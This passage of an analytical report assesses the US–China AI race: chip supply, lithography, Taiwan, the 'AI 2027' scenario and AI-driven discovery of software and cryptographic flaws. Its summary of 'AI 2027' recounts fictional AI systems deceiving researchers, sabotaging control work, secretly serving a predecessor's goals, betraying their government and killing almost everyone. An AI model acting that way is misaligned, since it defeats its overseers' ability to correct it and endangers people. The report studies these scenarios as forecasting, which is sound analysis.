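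More optimistic forecasts mostly measure domestic suppliers' market share rather than China's total supply of chips. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) projected that domestic chips would make up nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end market in 2026. When few Nvidia chips can enter the country legally, domestic suppliers can dominate the market without making enough chips to meet demand. The investment research firm Bernstein, however, expects Chinese production capacity to exceed domestic demand by 2028, according to Forkast. That is hard to reconcile with Huawei's rising prices and shortage of memory, unless Chinese companies want far fewer chips than their American competitors.

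China's developers also use Nvidia chips, so the gap in the computing power available to them is much smaller than the gap in chip production. If Washington cut off their access, the gap in computing power would widen toward the gap in production.

### Building Chinese lithography machines

Chinese companies have become good at making several kinds of chipmaking equipment. Domestic machines accounted for 35 per cent of Chinese chip factories' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. Their share of lithography purchases was only 18 per cent, and those machines were mostly for older chips and packaging.

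In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed Shanghai company, which Reuters identified as Aishengna, had started making immersion DUV machines. The company plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML installs roughly 130 in a typical year. The machines reportedly print 28-nanometre features in one exposure and could reach 7 nanometres through multipatterning. They still need testing. Many of their components come from Japan, so new export controls could stop production. At first, the machines may be useful to China mainly as a backup in case ASML is banned from servicing the machines it has sold there.

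EUV machines are much harder to build. ASML's light source fires a laser at droplets of molten tin, turning them into a hot gas that gives off EUV light. Mirrors then collect and focus the light, because lenses would absorb it. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a government-run project coordinated by Huawei had completed a prototype in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The prototype used parts from old ASML machines and could generate EUV light, but had not made a chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people involved in the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

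Progress reported since then has been on parts of a machine. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes it as three to five years from mass production. A team in Harbin has reached about 100 watts with a different method. ASML's production machines use about 600 watts. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a 15-watt machine would be roughly 40 times slower than ASML's, even if everything else worked equally well.

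South Korean specialists interviewed by Jo (2026) for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* suspected that the announcements were meant partly to persuade Washington that its controls were pointless and partly to attract funding. Experts doubted that China could build a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years.

AI Futures Project reached a similar view by comparing China's progress with ASML's. It judged the Shenzhen prototype comparable to demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC first used EUV for commercial 5-nanometre production in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. Adding that gap to 2025 gives a date of 2037 to 2039 for commercial 5-nanometre production with Chinese EUV machines. The same method gives 2033 to 2036 for DUV machines suited to 7-nanometre production. A second method, which counts from the start of each industry's development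 effort, gives similar or later dates.

ASML's history is only one case, so it is weak evidence of how quickly China will progress. China knows which approaches worked for ASML, can recruit its former engineers and can steal its designs, and AI may speed up some of the research. But ASML had world-leading suppliers and worked closely with the best chip factories, advantages that China's toolmakers lack. The news about Aishengna came after the forecast but does not overturn it. The Financial Times compared an earlier Chinese DUV prototype to an ASML machine from 2008, and ASML took until 2015 to get from that machine to the NXT:1980Di.

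### Rare earths, electricity and large clusters

China's strongest leverage against the controls comes from raw materials. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, lasers and many weapons. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them, and magnet shortages soon interrupted production at some foreign car factories. In October it announced much broader rules, which would have covered some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. These rules resembled America's foreign direct product rule and applied special scrutiny to materials for advanced chips.

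Washington had just extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, both sides agreed to suspend their newest measures for a year. Beijing had shown that it could make Washington suspend a technology control. Cutting off mineral supplies becomes less effective each time China does it, because it encourages other countries to build their own mines and refineries. But those take years to build, so a short American lead in AI would probably end before the West could replace Chinese supplies.

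China also has an advantage in energy, which Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* lists with raw materials among the critical inputs at the start of the AI supply chain. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and Anthropic concedes that Chinese energy is abundant and cheap. This makes it easier for China to tolerate inefficient chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips, draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system, according to Tom's Hardware. But China's supply of chips limits it far more than its supply of electricity. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, all of Huawei's 2026 output would use a little over two gigawatts, a tiny fraction of China's generating capacity.

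Huawei uses large clusters to compensate for weak chips. Its new SuperPoD joins up to 8,192 of them, whereas Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. Morgan Stanley's analysts think that such engineering is narrowing the effective gap. But while every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed, data between distant chips in a SuperPoD passes through shared links that can become congested. The design suits models that split their work among many specialised parts and use only a few for each word. Training is harder. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from the company's engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's chip supply also limits how many clusters it can build. Even on CFR's high estimates, it could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia racks.

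Huawei's longer-term plan, LogicFolding, is to stack two or more layers of processor circuits. It reports that a partly folded phone chip has 54 per cent more transistors per unit area. The plan relies on packaging, where China is strong, and American controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers. A two-layer stack works only if both layers do, which is harder to achieve with large AI dies. At the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1 per cent of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei plans its first folded Ascend chip for 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors made with a much finer process.

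### The American lead depends on Taiwan

TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced processors. It has begun production in Arizona, but most of its advanced factories are still in Taiwan, which China claims and could blockade or attack. A war could therefore stop most of the supply of new American AI chips, whether or not China captured the factories. China probably could not run them for long, since they need ASML's engineers and imported chemicals and parts.

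The United States would not immediately lose its advantage in computing power, because existing chips would keep working. Epoch AI projects that Huawei, using only Chinese memory, will make the equivalent of one million H100s in 2028. At that rate, Huawei would need 23 years to match Nvidia's 2026 production. China would also lose its supply of Nvidia chips, which its developers still use for most of their training.

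The American lead in models is more fragile because it is only months long and depends on continued progress. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year while computing capacity triples, capacity growth accounts for about 38 per cent of the combined progress (ln 3 ÷ ln 18). A halt in new chips would slow American developers by roughly that much, and by more if they had fewer chips for experiments. Chinese developers would slow too, but they could still catch up by copying methods that American companies had already found. By cutting off Taiwan's chips, China could deny the United States a decisive lead without matching American chips, but it would risk war with the United States.

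### When the gap might narrow

Chinese targets and optimistic forecasts cluster around 2028 to 2031, while most outside analysts expect little narrowing before 2030.

| Milestone | Chinese target or optimistic forecast | More sceptical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic 7-nanometre production | Trial line by about 2030 | Large-scale use of domestic DUV machines in the mid-2030s |
| EUV | First chips in 2028 | First chips in 2030; large-scale use in the late 2030s |
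| AI chip supply | Exceeds Chinese demand by 2028 | Huawei still far behind Nvidia in 2030 |
| Transistor density | Equal to a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031, through stacking | Nvidia stacks finer chips from 2028 |

The two columns often describe different achievements. China could complete a trial production line or a first working chip on Beijing's schedule and still be years away from producing millions of AI chips.

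China could narrow the gap somewhat without EUV by making more high-bandwidth memory. In Epoch AI's most favourable scenario, Chinese production of this memory grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, up to 20 times its 2026 output. That would still be only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. America's advantage in chip production is therefore likely to last until at least 2030, unless Taiwan's factories stop producing or Washington relaxes its export controls.

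## "AI 2027" and the argument that a short lead could widen

The argument that a lead of only a few months could be decisive depends on AI speeding up its own development. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, and a group of forecasters turned it into a detailed scenario, "AI 2027", in April 2025.

### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner's military example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the American-led coalition in numbers and had ample time to entrench. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Situational Awareness attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft. Aschenbrenner thinks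 a lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise expects AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a two- or three-year lead equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which matches the Gulf War gap, but a seven-month lead equals less than six years. To gain 20 years in seven months, military research would have to run at about 34 times its current speed.

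The Gulf War is also a favourable example. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition already had large numbers of aircraft and munitions, which it used to bomb Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground attack. Aschenbrenner argues that "mere months" could be enough if progress became fast enough, because superhuman hacking might shut down a rival's forces before anyone had built new weapons. The Gulf War provides no evidence for this claim about cyberattacks.

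*From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, describes the mechanism. Better algorithms had made AI training about three times more efficient each year. Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, whereas a leading laboratory employed a few hundred. If this increase in effort made algorithmic progress only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year and make training 100,000 times more efficient. Aschenbrenner expected the tenfold speed-up by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade, even if the last parts of a researcher's job proved hard to automate.

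Aschenbrenner did not think an American lead was safe. He expected China to steal the important algorithms and to build the largest data centres, because he thought electricity would be a tighter limit than chips. So far China has had plenty of electricity and too few chips, which makes the American position stronger than he feared. Lawfare noted that he was raising an investment fund based on the same thesis, which gave him a financial stake in it.

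### "AI 2027" step by step

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It describes each stage with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
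| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a capable but scatterbrained coder | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top experts at running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than the best human coders | 4 |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain's best systems | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 |

In the "AI 2027" scenario, algorithmic progress speeds up much less than the AI workforce grows. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times faster, because the company needs chips for its experiments and its AI is still poor at judging which experiments are worth running.

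In the scenario, China enters the race in mid-2026, about six months behind the United States and with 12 per cent of the world's AI compute. Its government merges the country's AI research into one project led by DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has already disconnected its main data centre from outside networks. By August DeepCent is two months behind, with an AI research progress multiplier of 10.

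At that point American companies together have 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and China has 10 per cent, but OpenBrain has only 20 per cent. Because China gives almost all its chips to one project, a sevenfold gap between the countries becomes roughly a twofold gap between their best projects. The United States can use its full advantage only if its companies pool their chips.

The theft also changes the lead more than the speed-up does. It helps DeepCent cut the gap from six months to two. Three months later, with OpenBrain's research running at least 50 times faster than normal, the gap has grown to only three months.

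### The two endings

In September 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them and sabotaging work meant to keep it under control. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. DeepCent is only two months behind, so stopping could give China the lead.

In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that secretly serves Agent-4's goals. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, and the American president refuses because the United States is winning. Both countries then let AI systems direct a huge military build-up. In 2029 those systems negotiate a peace treaty that serves their own interests, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

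In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, whose multiplier has reached 70, and builds a model with a multiplier of 20 whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result. The president then transfers the other leading American companies' chips to OpenBrain, which gives it half the world's AI compute, five times China's share. By February 2028 it is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150. The United States sets out to win outright, but makes a deal with China that July. DeepCent's AI secretly betrays Beijing during the negotiations, and in 2030 it helps bring down the Communist Party.

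The United States loses control of its own AI in the first ending and prevails in the second largely because China has lost control of its AI. It does not use its lead to defeat China by force in either ending, so the scenario supports the idea of a decisive military window less strongly than its place in the debate suggests. It more strongly supports the claim that a lead of two or three months is too short for the leader to stop and fix a dangerous model.

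### How the forecast compares with events

Kokotajlo and colleagues called much of their scenario guesswork, and thought the progress it depicts during 2027, from good research engineer to superhuman AI, could plausibly go five times faster or slower. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the forecasters, said the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Lifland's own median date for a superhuman coder was 2030, three years later than in the scenario.

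The AI Futures Project has since compared its scenario with reality. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concludes that AI has progressed at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace. At 75 per cent, the "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027. The group defines this as AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group is assessing its own forecast, and the result depends on which measures it includes. Even so, the April 2025 forecast has done well, since it predicted progress only somewhat faster than what has occurred.

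The predictions about China have been partly accurate. The predicted six-month lag was close to the six to nine months that the better measurements suggest, and the forecasters still consider 12 per cent a reasonable estimate of China's share of compute. But they have seen no sign that Beijing has merged its AI companies or made chips for them an overriding priority. Without such steps, the best Chinese project would have much less than half the compute of the best American one, and the lead would be harder to close than in the scenario. However, the forecasters also judged American companies' security to be worse than they had predicted, which would make theft easier.

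The group has also changed its mathematical model to include the time needed to train an AI that uses a better algorithm. In the earlier version, a better algorithm improved the AI immediately. The change makes a very fast takeoff less likely. The forecasts now also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so real dates could be later.

### What a seven-month lead would be worth

In a simple model, a lead can stay the same length in calendar time while growing in the amount of progress it represents. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when it automates AI research, and its progress immediately becomes ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches the same point seven months later, the leader is ahead by what would have been 70 months of progress at the old pace. With a threefold speedup, it would be ahead by 21 months.

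These figures are too high if algorithms improve faster but compute keeps growing at its usual rate. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute, and their multiplier applies only to algorithms. A tenfold multiplier would then make total progress 5.5 times as fast (half of 10 plus half of 1).

| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Lead if all progress speeds up equally | Lead if compute grows at the old pace |
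|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 21 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | 70 months | 39 months |
| 25 times | 175 months | 91 months |

Even 39 months of progress at the old pace would be a large gap. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so the gap would be about 45 points, compared with the five points that separated Kimi K3 from the best American model.

Yet the follower is still seven months behind in calendar time. Once it automates its own research, its progress speeds up too, and it reaches each level of capability seven months after the leader did. The leader will have advanced further by then, but the follower may already have what it needs to defend itself. The window for any particular weapon or method of attack is therefore seven months, unless the leader uses that time to stop or slow the follower.

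The lag can also grow if the follower has fewer chips and so advances more slowly. Suppose the leader takes *T* months to climb from automated research to some higher level, and the follower climbs at a fraction *s* of the leader's speed. If the follower starts *L* months later, its lag at the higher level is

*L* + *T*(1/*s* − 1).

In "AI 2027", DeepCent advances at half OpenBrain's speed, mainly because it has less compute. If OpenBrain started a nine-month climb with a seven-month lead, DeepCent would take 18 months to make the same climb and finish 16 months behind. A theft during the climb would shorten that lag, since DeepCent could skip the steps OpenBrain had already completed.

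### Diminishing returns to research

An AI that improves AI does not necessarily start a runaway process, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express the contest between these forces as a number, *r*. It is the number of times AI software doubles in capacity when the total research effort put into it doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research. Each doubling then takes

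2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before, if the number of chips stays the same. Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

In one of their examples, the first doubling takes a month. If *r* is 3, the next three take 19, 12 and about 8 days, and progress keeps accelerating until it approaches some physical limit. If *r* is 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days. Software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year, which is roughly comparable to today's annual progress from software and hardware combined.

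The evidence does not settle whether *r* is above or below 1. The best estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These estimates come from years when researchers had a growing supply of chips. After allowing for a fixed supply, Eth and Davidson put *r* for AI at roughly 0.5 to 2.

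A seven-month lead would grow in either case. With *r* at 0.7, the leader's software would improve about 17-fold in seven months, compared with about fivefold at the pace Eth and Davidson estimate for today. With *r* at a constant 1.4, doubling times would shorten so quickly that the leader would reach the physical limit in under six months, before the follower had automated its research at all. The leader would then stop pulling away and the follower could reach the same limit, so an intelligence explosion would not necessarily make the window longer, though it would make it more dangerous.

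### Limits from chips, data and training time

A million automated researchers cannot run a million experiments at once if they share the same chips. Aschenbrenner considers this the most important obstacle, and his estimate of a tenfold speed-up allows for it generously. A millionfold increase in research effort would produce that speed-up if each tenfold increase in effort made progress only 47 per cent faster. This assumption fails if every advance needs a fixed amount of experimentation, because extra researchers would add nothing once all the chips were busy.

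Situational Awareness reports James Bradbury's observation that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the leading companies. This may be because academics have few chips, which would suggest that automated researchers would need more chips too. But it may also be because the companies employ many of the best researchers and keep their methods secret, so the observation cannot show how much automated researchers would need additional chips.

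Automated researchers could also use chips more efficiently. They could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and learn from smaller trials. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson concede that returns may diminish faster if the supply of chips is fixed. Growing compute has let researchers try methods that work only at larger scales, and each new scale may have offered easy gains.

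A shortage of chips for experiments would slow both countries, but it would hurt China more. It would reduce the leader's speed-up and make it harder for the follower to keep pace. America's compute advantage would therefore matter most if the intelligence explosion were weak.

A shortage of data could also slow the self-improvement loop that both Aschenbrenner's essay and "AI 2027" depend on, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out. Lifland suspects that including data in the group's model would push its forecasts later, especially if developers cannot rely fully on training examples written by AI.

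Training also takes time. Suppose the first training run after automation lasts two months, and each later run takes a fraction *k* of the time of the one before. Any number of runs would take at most 2/(1 − *k*) months in total. That is 20 months if each run is 10 per cent shorter than the last, and eight months if each is 25 per cent shorter. In both cases a follower seven months behind would begin its own series of runs before the leader had finished.

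### Factories and weapons

Software can improve in weeks, but robots, missiles and drones have to be manufactured. In the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", OpenBrain starts converting American car factories in February 2028. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so a tenth of its car factories might produce 100,000 robots a month. In the scenario, robot production is on course for a million a month by mid-2028.

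Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that this would be faster than any conversion in history, but argue that superintelligent systems could direct every worker and supplier at once. They also cite, with great scepticism, Jensen Huang's statement that Elon Musk built a giant data centre in about a tenth of the normal time. In the other ending, production reaches a million robots a month only at the end of 2028, about a year after OpenBrain builds Agent-5. They estimate that an economy run entirely by robots would double in about a year.

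A seven-month window would close before that first doubling. China also builds far more cars than the United States, so it might convert its factories faster once it had similar AI. A short lead could still be decisive through software alone, or through weapons that are effective in small numbers, but building an overwhelming robot army would require a longer lead or a follower that the leader had already crippled.

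### How much AI sped up research in 2026

Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding vary widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, which found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated a fourfold speed-up on average, though people who build AI may overrate it. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes coding twice as fast.

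The forecast depends heavily on the starting point. Kokotajlo assumes that the gain from AI (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would mark the arrival of the automated coder. On these assumptions, reaching that point takes 21 months from a twofold speed-up, 13 months from the Anthropic survey's figure, and 33 months from the top of METR's range. The last two estimates differ by 20 months, nearly three times the length of the American lead.

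Faster coding also speeds up AI progress by much less than the headline number. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that AI made all the human work in AI research, not just coding, about 1.7 times more productive. If labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress grows with the square root of each, algorithms would improve about 1.3 times faster. If algorithms account for half of all progress, overall progress would be about 1.15 times faster. At that rate, a seven-month lead would give the leader only about as much progress as eight months at the old pace.

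Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a much larger change in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build its successors. He can see unreleased models and internal experiments that outsiders cannot. Anthropic benefits when people believe its products are powerful, but he was using the claim to argue for slowing down, which could reduce its sales. Public test scores had not shown such a jump when the AI Futures Project published its update, which put growth on Epoch AI's index at 15 points a year, against an average of 14 since September 2024. Those scores would miss much of an acceleration that began inside the companies in the summer.

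According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and its allies think full self-improvement may be only months away. The public measurements so far fit better with Huang's view that it is just another step in AI's normal development.

Those measurements are a weak test, because most of the gain may come from automating the last few tasks. If AI did 70 per cent of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would finish 3.3 times faster. At 90 per cent the speed-up would be tenfold, and at 99 per cent a hundredfold, if there were enough chips for the experiments. Small gains in 2026 could therefore be followed by a sudden acceleration, or by a long delay if the remaining tasks, such as choosing which ideas to pursue, prove much harder to automate than writing code.

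## Claude Mythos: a lead of some months in finding software flaws

A short AI lead is most likely to matter in software, where the leader can use it without first building a factory. The first real case began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before hostile hackers had anything comparable.

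### What the model could do

Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider crash a machine, steal data or take control. Finding the serious mistakes used to require scarce experts. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, nearly all of them without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

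Anthropic attributes these results to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. If that is right, a lead in hacking may not last much longer than a lead in programming, because a rival that builds a model that programs equally well would also gain much of the hacking ability.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that there was a lead. He called Glasswing a public relations success and said it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models did. He also objected that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding the details.

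Firefox offers some independent evidence, because its developer, Mozilla, used several models on the same code. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in the browser in April 2026, more than in all of 2025, when it averaged 21.5 a month (Security Boulevard, *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month*, 2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits the model with 271 flaws fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. Mozilla's engineers rated 180 of these high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Roughly another 37 of the month's fixes came from Mythos Preview, and about as many came from other AI models.

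Mozilla's experience partly supports Schneier, though. Mozilla had already built an automated system for finding and confirming flaws with Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and monthly fixes had risen to between 60 and 70 before April. Its engineers credit their improved methods as much as the better models. They did not compare the models under equal conditions, so the April figures don't show how much Mythos Preview added and how much a larger search would have found anyway.

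### Repairing software during the head start

Glasswing began with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use of Mythos. Its *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May reported that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

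Fixing flaws soon became harder than finding them, because somebody has to confirm each one, write a correction, test it and send it to users. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and few open-source projects have that many engineers. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of only 97 repairs, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) relayed to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. That is 6 per cent in the programme's first six weeks, a pace at which repairing them all would take about two years. The pace probably improved, since maintainers had received many of the reports only recently, but the model was clearly finding flaws much faster than volunteers could fix them.

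### How long Anthropic led its American rivals

By 1 September at the latest, just under five months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI had caught up or nearly so. That day, it said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability and that it would at first restrict the strongest abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI used its own scale, so the statement does not prove that the two models were equal.

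The lead may have ended sooner. In the summer, British and American government testers reported that four publicly released closed models had completed a simulated attack on a company network, which only a few models could do before. The testers did not name the models, and some may have been Anthropic's.

The companies expected attackers to catch up soon. In late August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote in an open letter that there was "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", which Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes as a matter of months.

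### How long the lead over China lasted

Anthropic's paper *2028* quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote, in response to Mythos Preview, that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". One quotation, chosen by a company that wants tighter export controls, is weak evidence of what Chinese analysts in general thought, but the analyst's alarm fits the test results of the following months.

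Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, a little over three months after the Mythos announcement. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with unnamed leading American models and with GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model for hacking. The assessment used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in one component of the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack on each. The other test is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

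| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated network, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Simulated network, complete attacks in 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so K3 could score 32.2 per cent without completing any task. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) said the result challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models. The result also suggests that hacking ability does not follow automatically from programming skill, in which K3 was close to the best American models.

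These scores are comparable because the same testers ran every model. They switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure the models' full ability, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The results are less informative about real operations, because the simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contained a route its designers had put there on purpose.

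Moonshot narrowed the gap quickly. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it reported that the model scored 81 per cent on a hacking test, compared with 33 per cent for K3, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The score was 90.5 per cent before the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. K3's 33 per cent is so close to the governments' figure of 32.2 that Moonshot probably used ExploitBench too. If so, K3.1 Pro scored higher than the American average of 76.2 per cent in July. But a developer may allow its model more attempts, better tools or more computing time than outside testers would, so the two scores do not support a precise ranking.

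The British institute's own tests of K3.1 Pro are better evidence. The institute tests models on single skills, at four levels of difficulty, and on simulated networks (AISI). It found K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and put China four to seven months behind in hacking. This continued a trend that the institute had noticed before K3. By July, its results showed that the gap between open-weight and closed models had shrunk during 2026, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026).

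K3 was still far behind Mythos Preview more than three months after the announcement, but K3.1 Pro had caught up within six and a half months. The American lead therefore lasted between three and six and a half months from the announcement. Anthropic's employees had already used the model for six weeks by then, so the whole lead lasted roughly five to eight months. That is shorter than the nine to eleven months that scaling01 projected China would need to match the model in general capability. These dates cover only released models.

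China was still behind after matching Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5.1, which it was offering to vetted security teams by early October. A leader can have a series of such windows, each lasting from the arrival of a new model until the follower matches it.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

A second window opened late in 2026 in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery, but said there was no immediate threat to the public.

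Both companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects America's most sensitive networks and intercepts foreign communications, told operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer methods. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre's technology chief confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said it would remain "the domain of national security".

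A programmer can correct an ordinary software flaw with a few lines of code, but these weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so users have to replace the algorithms. The post-quantum standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, already provide replacements that rest on different mathematics. An executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the federal deadline for adopting them from 2035 to 2030, and new equipment for national security systems must use them from 1 January 2027, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their switch in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. In Britain, post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of internet traffic.

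There is some doubt about the new standards too. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two of them. The attack is not practical, but Anthropic said it had become "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. Anthropic and OpenAI say this work is unrelated to the weaknesses they announced five days later.

AI codebreaking had advanced quickly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and in a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. As late as July, these findings affected no system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could not be better. The world was already replacing its public-key cryptography, so AI could test the new candidates before everyone depended on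 them.

The time defenders have depends partly on China. If Chinese models trail in this kind of mathematics by the same four to seven months as in hacking, they could find the same weaknesses between April and July 2027. By then the two companies would have finished their switch or be close to it, but many government agencies could still have years of work ahead. The Chinese discoveries could come earlier, because the American ones were made before the announcement. The public warning may also speed up the search, since other laboratories now know there is something to find.

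### Using a flaw or repairing it

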